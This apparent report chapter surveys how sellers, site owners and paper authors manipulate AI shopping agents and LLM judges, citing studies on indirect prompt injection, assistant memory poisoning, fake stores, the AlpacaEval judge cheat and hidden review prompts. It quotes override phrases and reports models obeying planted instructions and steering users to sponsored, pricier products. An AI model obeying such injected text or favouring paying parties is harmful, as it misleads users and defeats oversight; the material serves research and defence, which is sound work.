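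| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gets the "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three agents responded more to a rating increase of a tenth of a star than to a 10% price cut. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rose by that much could charge 67% more and keep the same share of sales, which gives sellers a strong reason to buy reviews.

The agents were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" label, but an ad could still help a product by moving it up the page. After accounting for the label's penalty, a product that an ad moves from the bottom row to the top sees its chance of being chosen rise from 10% to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1, and to only 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

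No position was best for every agent. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose that one 12% of the time and the one to its right 27% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so the bias doesn't come from page layout alone.

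### A better title

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. They ran 200 trials in each category to find each product's share of purchases, then picked one product at random from those that had sold. A second AI, acting for the seller, received the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of all eight products. It had to write a more appealing title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new title.

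The average gain was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages come mostly from a few large gains. In three quarters of the product and buyer pairs, the change could have been due to chance.

One of the successes was a mouse pad. Its original title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned only later that the leather was PU, a synthetic imitation. The new title began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". The product's share of purchases rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

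The new title is arguably more honest than the old one because it discloses the material sooner. But the desk pad was the same, and its extra sales came from competitors such as Amazon Basics, which could rewrite their own titles the next day. The experiment let only one seller rewrite a title, once, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after every seller had done the same.

### What changed with newer models

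Some weaknesses shrank as models improved. In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest one 64% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. But when one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Sonnet 4 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, failing to choose it 29% of the time compared with 7%. In some failed trials, the agent's explanation described the better price or rating as a display error.

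An update can also undo a seller's work without making the agent clearly better or worse. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although its listing had not changed. A seller who had optimized for the preview would have had to start again, but an automated seller can repeat the trials whenever the model changes.

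*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that a listing's position mattered mostly when models used little reasoning effort. The company running the agent can therefore reduce this bias by paying for more computation. The results suggest that the listing's contents, which sellers control more directly, may then matter more than its position.

### What happened on Etsy

Laboratory experiments show what sellers could do. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs that real sellers had changed their listings. Their paper, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, uses more than six million Etsy listings, about a million from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and five million from after it.

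The researchers measured how well a listing's text predicts an AI's decision about it. GPT-5-mini selected or passed over each listing. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those decisions, once with the text and once without. If the smaller model gives the actual decision a probability of 50% without the text and 80% with it, the text supplies log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits of usable information. The maximum is 1 bit, because the sample contained equal numbers of both decisions.

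Listings from before ChatGPT supplied 0.645 bits on average, and later ones supplied 0.143 bits more. That is roughly like raising the probability of the correct prediction from 78% to 86%. The increase was above average for goods such as electronics and close to zero for art, books and music, where buyers may dislike signs of AI.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations for the rise. To see whether sellers' use of ChatGPT to write listings could account for it, they had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings, and the measure rose by only 0.018 bits. The measure didn't rise at all for official drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, so a general change over time is an unlikely cause. In a survey, the newer listings were about as informative to people as the older ones, so sellers hadn't just become clearer for everyone.

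More usable information makes an AI's decision about a product more predictable, but not necessarily more favorable, since a listing can do this by being easy to reject. "Junk" and "scarce" were among the words that made decisions more predictable, while cheerful words tended to make them less predictable.

The timing is also hard to interpret. The measure jumped right after ChatGPT's release, declined, then rose again after ChatGPT gained the ability to search live listings in late 2024. The later rise fits the idea that sellers were adapting to AI shoppers, but the first jump fits less well, because ChatGPT couldn't yet read new listings and sellers had little to gain from writing for it. The data came from a single collection in November 2025, so the listings from before the release are ones that sellers had kept for at least three years. Age alone doesn't explain the result, though, because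 the measure showed no trend among those listings.

The study doesn't show that sellers intended to write for AI, and Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that it does. Some sellers may have done so deliberately, while others may have copied successful listings without knowing why they worked. *The Quiet Rewrite*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, notes that sellers in online forums were discussing how to optimize for automation, which suggests that some did it deliberately. But the summary also says art sellers "held back", which implies a motive when the pattern could have other causes.

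It is also unclear how much sellers gained. Among newer listings, an extra bit was associated with 82% more reviews, a rough measure of sales. The figure fell to 15.5% after the researchers accounted for the seller and the listing's age. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits would correspond to about 2% more reviews.

### Markets where both sides use agents

Sellers can also use their own agents to answer customers' questions and make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid for the offer they chose.

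Some businesses added false awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about competitors or planted instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often directed all of their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews were especially effective on the two small models. These results fit the prediction that crude attacks become less effective on well-maintained systems, but a seller can still profit from them wherever a company uses a cheap or outdated model.

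Every model, including the stronger ones, tended to accept the first offer it received, which won 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. If an agent accepts the first adequate offer, a restaurant that answers in one second with a $12 meal beats one that answers in five seconds with the same meal for $9. Reply speed then becomes a signal that sellers can manipulate without improving the food. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

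Agents also did worse when they had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Sellers might therefore benefit from filling the search results with near-duplicates of their own business, though the experiment didn't test this.

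### A true statement that misleads

A seller may be able to exploit a newer model's caution without breaking a store's rules. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, invented a material called "blizyester" and added a line to a listing saying, truthfully, that the product didn't contain it. An agent that looked up the word would find planted web pages linking it to dementia, and might then mark down every competing product without the same assurance.

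The researchers tested the idea on lists of seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes, using similar invented terms and simulated search results. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable on most of the lists, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly weren't. Each company's stronger model was more likely to look up the unfamiliar term. When the agent couldn't search, the extra line had little effect, so a seller whose trick failed would usually lose nothing.

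A real attacker would also have to get the planted pages into the agent's search results. An invented word makes that easier because it creates a data void, a search term with few or no other results. A store could allow "free from" claims only for substances on an approved list, which would block "free from blizyester" without requiring the store to judge whether a description is too persuasive.

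### Fake stores and fake deals

A fake store can copy a real one and offer a lower price, so it doesn't need to persuade an agent that its product is better. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 2026) reported that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real shops and that shopping agents often couldn't tell the difference. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. An analysis by Podqi found that more than 18% of AI chatbots' answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites. "Invalid" could include dead links, so the share of answers that led to fraud may be much lower.

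*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If the runs were split equally, the other eight models bought it 42% of the time on average, and Claude Opus avoided it in all 684 of its runs. That would suggest Claude Opus has a true failure rate below about 0.5% on this test.

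Repeating a test thousands of times gives a precise figure for that test, but it can't show how agents respond to other kinds of fakes. The 37% also isn't the share of real purchases that go to scammers, since most shoppers rarely see such a deal. A model that rejects an obvious fake may still accept a subtler one. Claude models were among the most vulnerable to the claim about blizyester.

### When the agent's operator earns more from one product

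The company running the agent may also want it to favor certain products. Google extended advertising to its AI answers on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested whether models would recommend a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. According to Shopifreaks, 15 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

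In the mock store, by contrast, agents marked down sponsored products. There, "Sponsored" was a label on the page, which they could treat as a reason for doubt. In the flight experiment, the encouragement came from the operator, whose instructions developers train models to follow. A seller who pays the operator may therefore have more influence than one who rewrites a listing, and a filter for manipulative listings wouldn't detect that influence.

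*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment and looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective, a short request for a comparison table, reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. It wouldn't help if the operator left the cheaper flight out of the data the model received, and users have to think to ask for a table.

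### Which signals would cost more to fake

A hard-to-earn signal, such as a badge or rating, helps an agent only if it comes from someone other than the seller. In the mock store, the "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%. A real store can control who gets that label, but a fake store on the open web can print it on every product for free, so the agent needs to get badges and ratings directly from a marketplace it trusts and ignore copies on a seller's page.

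Merchant checks would help most against fake stores. An agent's operator could refuse to send money to any shop until someone had confirmed the business's identity and matched it to its website and bank account. A scammer can copy a shop's pages in minutes, but getting a bank account in the shop's name is much harder. But such checks don't show whether the products are any good.

Amazon sellers secretly refunded reviewers who bought their products, so that the reviews would count as verified purchases. Suppose a product has 100 reviews averaging 4 stars. Adding about 11 five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.1 stars and cost $220, at $20 each including the refund. If agents responded as GPT-4.1 did in the mock store, the product's share of purchases could rise from 10% to 20%. In a market with 1,000 purchases a month and a profit of $5 on each, the seller would earn an extra $500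 a month, so the fake reviews would pay for themselves in about two weeks.

Returns data would be harder to fake because it covers every buyer, not just those who write reviews. Suppose buyers have returned 200 of the product's 1,000 units sold. To cut the return rate from 20% to 10%, the seller would have to arrange another 1,000 purchases with no returns, which would cost $20,000 at the same price. But returns data takes weeks to accumulate, and people return clothes more often than toothpaste whatever the quality. A seller could also pay unhappy buyers to keep the product, so the store would have to count refunds as well as returned parcels. And a competitor could raise the rate by buying the product and sending it back, for little more than the cost of postage.

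Refunds can also reduce what a dishonest seller earns. If the marketplace holds the payment until the buyer has received the product and had time to complain, a fake store that never ships the product earns nothing, even if it fooled the agent. A refund promise in the seller's own listing doesn't protect the buyer in this way, because a scammer can write one too.

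## 2023 to 2026: Instructions to AI systems hidden in web pages

Sellers write most of the text on a product page to persuade a shopping agent that the product is good. They can also try indirect prompt injection by including an instruction to the agent, such as to recommend their brand and leave out the others.

### Why a model may obey the pages it reads

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of hiding instructions to AI systems in web pages and tested it on real products. The model receives retrieved pages in the same input as its instructions, so it may follow a sentence from a page as an instruction, even if it can tell where the sentence came from.

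Greshake and colleagues compared processing web pages that contain hidden instructions to running code from an unknown source. Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems usually took technical skill, but here an attacker only has to write a sentence in plain English, which makes the method attractive to people who want to make money from it.

At the time, Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could summarize the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also found that after an injection, a model might search for evidence to support the attacker's claim, or summarize the search results selectively. The user could then see a false claim with citations that the attacker hadn't supplied.

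An injection can also work in stages, starting with a short instruction to fetch a longer one from another address. This leaves little on the first page for a filter to find. An assistant that reads and sends email could spread the instruction to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

### What hidden instructions share with hidden keywords

Like hidden keywords and cloaking, hidden instructions rely on machines reading text that people don't see. A search engine or agent can look for all three by comparing what people see with what machines read. Some academics have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers in the same way.

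Hidden instructions can do more than hidden keywords, which could only change a page's rank. Suppose a hotel hides text on its page telling an AI travel agent to drop every other hotel in town from its comparison. If the agent obeys, the hotel has removed its competitors without outranking any of them. If the agent can also send email or make payments, the hidden text can tell it to do those things too, even for purposes unrelated to hotels.

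Search ranking still gives some protection, because an agent has to retrieve a page before it can follow the instructions hidden there. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that attackers could use ordinary SEO to get their pages retrieved. And while a page stuffed with keywords had to rank near the top to earn much, a hidden instruction may work from any page the model reads.

### How common hidden instructions are

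*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such instructions appear on real websites. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers checked matches individually or in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of two databases of internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

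The injections had various purposes, and some had more than one. A host in the table is roughly one website.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
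| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only about a tenth of the injections resemble web spam. Many are meant to keep AI systems away or make their output useless, whereas keyword stuffing was meant to attract search engines. The most common injection is a request for a series of random numbers.

Even 1,521 is too high a count of the businesses that have tried promotion by injection. One host accounts for 541 of these cases, nearly all on separate pages. Each tells the model that its page is the authoritative source on some subject and that it should trust no other. Another 48 cases, on 23 hosts, promote job candidates rather than businesses. Copying is common across the whole collection, where 54 templates account for 95% of cases.

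About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Most of these were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends with a page. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. The rest were in ordinary page elements, but 92% of those that the researchers could still find in January 2026 were invisible, usually because the text was too close in color to its background.

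The sites' own operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and fewer than 2% were in visitors' comments and posts. The rest came from contributors such as companies posting job advertisements. This doesn't look like the expected move to trusted sites that accept public contributions. However, most of these operators weren't promoting anything, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where an outsider would be most likely to plant an instruction.

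Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites. Because AI search engines favor well-known sites, the chance of encountering an injection in a typical search is probably lower than one in 124,000.

A keyword search misses new wording, and this one also missed instructions inside images. A site could also show its instructions only to AI agents, which would be a new form of cloaking. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find injections of that kind. Subtler instructions could be common without appearing in these figures.

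Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found pranks, attempts at promotion, and harmless instructions for AI summaries to include added context. One site had instructions meant to lure AI agents to a page that never finished loading. At least one promotional instruction seemed to come from an automated SEO tool, which would make it easy to repeat on many sites. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published.

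Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also seems to reserve "malicious" for theft and destruction, in which case the figure doesn't cover promotion.

### How often they worked

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. For each instruction, they gave every model the page in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs.

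| Format of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Model produced no usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models obeyed the hidden instructions most often, 8% of the time when they received plain text. Khodayari and colleagues say this is because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that something was hidden, so an instruction in white letters looks like any other sentence. HTML keeps those signs, but it is much longer, and some pages didn't fit into some models' input.

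Failed runs don't explain why models obeyed less often with HTML than with plain text. Excluding runs with no usable output, models obeyed about 1.4% of the time with HTML, still well below the rate for plain text. Snapshots rarely caused failures, and models obeyed at the same low rate as with HTML, perhaps partly because the snapshots omitted some of the hidden text. A developer who strips pages down to plain text saves computing power but removes useful evidence of manipulation.

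Proprietary models such as GPT followed the hidden instructions in only 5 of 800 runs. This fits the expectation that crude attacks become less effective on well-maintained systems. But site owners had written these instructions for any AI that visited, and a model that is only writing a summary has no tools to misuse. An attack designed for one agent could work much more often. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

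### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) described an injection that reaches an AI assistant through a link the user clicks, so the assistant doesn't have to find the attacker's page. Many AI assistants accept links that open the assistant with a message already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant receives a request to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its memory alongside the user's preferences, it may favor the company when answering a different question weeks later.

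Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links people received by email. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Microsoft gives no success rates but reports that several of the tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

Models are commonly defended by having them obey users and ignore instructions in web pages. That may not stop this method, because the instruction arrives in what looks like the user's own message. The Common Crawl study would probably have missed these prompts too, since they don't tell the model to ignore anything.

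The effect can also last much longer, because a saved memory can affect any later answer until the user deletes it, while hidden text on a page affects only the answers for which the model reads that page. Microsoft adds that if an assistant treats a site as authoritative, it may also trust the comments strangers post there.

Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead and to look through their assistant's saved memories, but few people are likely to do this regularly. An assistant could protect more people by asking for permission before it saves anything from a message that a link filled in. Security teams can also search for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but a company can easily word its links differently.

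### How developers defend against injected instructions

Developers train models to give instructions from some sources more authority than instructions from others. The developer's instructions usually outrank the user's, and text from a web page should have no authority of its own. During training, developers give the model pages with planted instructions and reward it for completing the user's task without following them. But a model can't ignore every instruction it reads on a page. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on the program's website, the agent has to follow those steps and no other instructions on the page.

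To apply this ranking, the model has to know where each piece of text came from. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. An application might put a marker before and after each web page and tell the model to treat nothing between them as an instruction. An attacker who knew the closing marker could write it on the page and put an instruction after it, so the application should choose a new random marker each time.

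An agent can also check whether a person would see the text. In the Common Crawl study, 87% of the injections were invisible, so Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. As with cloaking, checking for it can mean displaying the page as a browser would. Honest sites hide text too, for instance in closed menus and in image descriptions for blind visitors, so an agent that discarded all hidden text would lose some useful information. It would still read an instruction posted openly in a product review.

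Limits on what an agent may do can protect the user even when the model follows an injected instruction. If ordinary software outside the model lets a shopping agent pay only approved shops and ship only to its owner's address, an injected instruction can't make it send money to a stranger. If the limits are only written in the model's instructions, the attacker may get the model to ignore them. Limits don't help much against an instruction to recommend the wrong headphones, because recommending headphones is part of the agent's job.

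The agent can ask the user before taking an action that is sometimes legitimate. For a payment, the request should show the recipient and amount from the payment system, because a hijacked model might misstate them. Developers also have to use such requests sparingly, because someone who approves 50 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading the requests and may then approve a harmful one.

### The attack rates that developers report

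Some developers publish the results of their prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic reported the figures below for Claude Opus 4.5. The figures for later models come from news coverage of the developers' cards: VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6, and The Decoder for Opus 5.

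| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browsing, 100 adaptive attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% without extra safeguards, 57.1% with them |
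| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 2.94–3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 web browsing scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 blocked every attack on its coding work but was easy to hijack when it operated a computer through the screen. If each of the 200 attempts there had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded every time. At least one succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, which suggests that every attempt failed on some tasks while attempts often succeeded on others. The 17.8% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one task.

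OpenAI's August 2026 update to its system card reports that one version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that the model read. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap suggests that resistance to hostile users doesn't guarantee resistance to hostile web pages.

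Opus 5's perfect score in web browsing doesn't establish that the problem is gone. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with seeing no successful attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark provides better evidence of progress. Its attack success rate for 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic also lists prompt injection as the area of agent safety in which Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8.

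Companies' results are hard to compare because each company tests different things. In spring 2026, Anthropic published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI published a single score, for attacks that arrived through connected services, and Google published none, according to VentureBeat. None of the models in the table was still the newest by December, and Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5.1, in September. Fixed defenses generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so a low attack success rate on a list of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than the same rate against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

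### Commands and false claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests showed that a model trained to resist injected commands can still accept a false statement as true. For example, a camera maker's page might contain an order to recommend its camera, followed by a false statement that the camera came first in an independent test. The agent can reject the order without any information about cameras, because the user never authorized the page to give orders. It can't reject the statement for that reason, since it opened the page to get information about the camera.

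The defenses against commands therefore help only partly against claims. Marking outside text helps a little if the model then takes into account that the seller wrote the claim. A check for hidden text would catch a claim in white letters, but the camera maker can print it in black, and it may then persuade human visitors too.

Some attackers combine a command with marketing copy. The most aggressive prompts that Microsoft found told the assistant to remember whole passages of copy, including the product's features. An assistant that refuses to save anything from a link will block the command, but the company can still publish the same copy on its website, where the assistant may read it during an ordinary search.

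Limiting the agent's powers and asking for confirmation remain useful, because they don't depend on how the attacker influenced the model. They can stop a fraudulent payment whether it results from a false invoice or a command. But if the user only wants to know which camera to buy, there is no dangerous action to block. To measure this weakness, a developer would have to plant false claims instead of commands and count how often they changed the recommendation.

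## 2023 to 2026: People who write for AI graders

An agent choosing a camera can compare the maker's claims with what other sites report, but an LLM judge usually has only the author's work to go on. Companies submit their models' answers to LLM judges to rank high on a leaderboard. Some reviewers paste manuscripts into a chatbot, so LLMs also judge researchers' papers. Some employers and teachers use LLMs to assess applications and essays.

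### Preferences that have little to do with quality

Organizers can reduce an LLM judge's tendency to favor the first of two answers by running every comparison in both orders. A preference for longer answers is harder to correct, because the author controls length and longer answers are sometimes better. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) cite older figures in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showing that GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and people 64%. Removing the whole preference would therefore also penalize detail that readers want.

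In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers that people had already reviewed. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to unclear writing than people did, and several devoted a larger share to reproducibility. An author who knew this could spend less time explaining the idea and more time listing experimental settings. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B also scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored two of the three sets of papers about half a point lower.

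AI judges probably have other biases that nobody has named. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), describes BiasScope, a system that uses one model to propose possible biases and then tests whether they mislead a judge. Even powerful models were wrong more than half the time on the resulting benchmark. The benchmark was designed to provoke mistakes, so this isn't a normal error rate. But someone writing for an AI judge could search for biases in the same way.

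### An answer that ignored the question

Zheng and colleagues tested how well a program could cheat on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, by returning the same text for every question instead of answering it. The benchmark used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers.

Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The judge's prompt contained the question, two labeled answers, and a request for the label of the better one, and the text that worked exploited this layout. In it, the researchers imitated the end of an answer, told the judge to ignore everything above, and added a fake question, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. Since the empty answers were equally good, the judge tended to pick the first, which the researchers had marked with their own program's label. They also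 designed the text to work when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers.

A short, useless answer won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers then added a string of odd characters, found by trying random changes and keeping the ones that helped. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. Without the length correction, the answer with the added string won 76.9%, so a correction meant to stop padding raised its score by almost ten points.

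The researchers developed the cheat without the benchmark's questions, using ten questions from a public collection, the published prompt, and paid access to the judge. Keeping the exact prompt secret might not have helped much. With a small Llama model as the judge, a text tuned on reworded prompts still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. A filter for improbable text didn't reliably catch the cheat.

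Anyone who read a single answer would have noticed the cheat, so it mainly threatens leaderboards that nobody checks. The judge model is also old, but Al Masoud and colleagues report that in later tests the strongest attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o. Rewording the judge's prompt in those tests changed its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. Putting random markers around each answer, like those around web pages, would make a fake layout harder to write, though a string of characters found by automated search might still work.

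### Choosing the best of many attempts

A company can also gain by entering many times and publishing only its best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. The voters are people, but the method works with any grader whose scores vary by chance.

Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

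That gap is well within the margin of error of roughly 20 points, which is why repeated entries help. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, by luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company can gain more by choosing the one that voters like. How much more is unclear, because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

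Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark with an LLM judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the rules.

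### Hidden prompts in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for good reviews. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such preprints. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, and seven of those used identical wording, which suggests copying. The longest instruction listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of figures.

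The true number is probably higher, because authors could hide a prompt in the version they submitted for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke a ban on using AI. Lin rejects this defense because they could have set a trap with an instruction that didn't benefit them.

Writing for AI reviewers helps an author only if a reviewer uses AI, but that is now likely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of getting at least one of them.

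Whether the prompt works depends heavily on the model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple prompts could raise acceptance to 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without the prompts, so the prompts could add little.

Li, Xiong and colleagues altered a font so that a person saw an ordinary copyright notice where the software read an instruction to give only a positive review. They measured the effect on papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows their results for papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

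| Model | Papers scored below 8 without the prompt | Share of those raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% |

Without the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash marked down only about 8% of the papers and gave the rest high scores. The prompt worked on most of the papers it had marked down. GPT-5.4 was stricter and much harder to manipulate, which fits the expectation that crude attacks become less effective on well-maintained systems.

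The reviewer's instructions to the model also matter. In Lin's own test, a hidden prompt had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But an author can improve the prompt before submitting. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes a loop in which one model writes a hidden prompt, a stand-in reviewer scores the paper, and the first model revises the prompt until the score reaches 10. In *SafeReview* (2026), prompts optimized against AI reviewers raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. Training a reviewer against an attacker that kept adapting helped only slightly more than training it on fixed attacks.

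### Rewriting a paper openly

Organizers can look for hidden prompts by comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible in an image of the page. Lin likens this to the test for cloaking. The comparison should also catch the altered font, but it can't catch an author who changes the visible text to suit an AI reviewer.

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, then had the model rewrite the paper without human supervision or new experiments. They call this paper laundering, and it cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompts and models, the rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

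Most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding emphatic words like "robust" and hedging words like "typically". Many of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results didn't support. No independent experts scored the two versions, so some rewritten papers may have been easier to read. But the rewriting added unsupported claims and still raised the average score, so the higher scores clearly don't just reflect better science.

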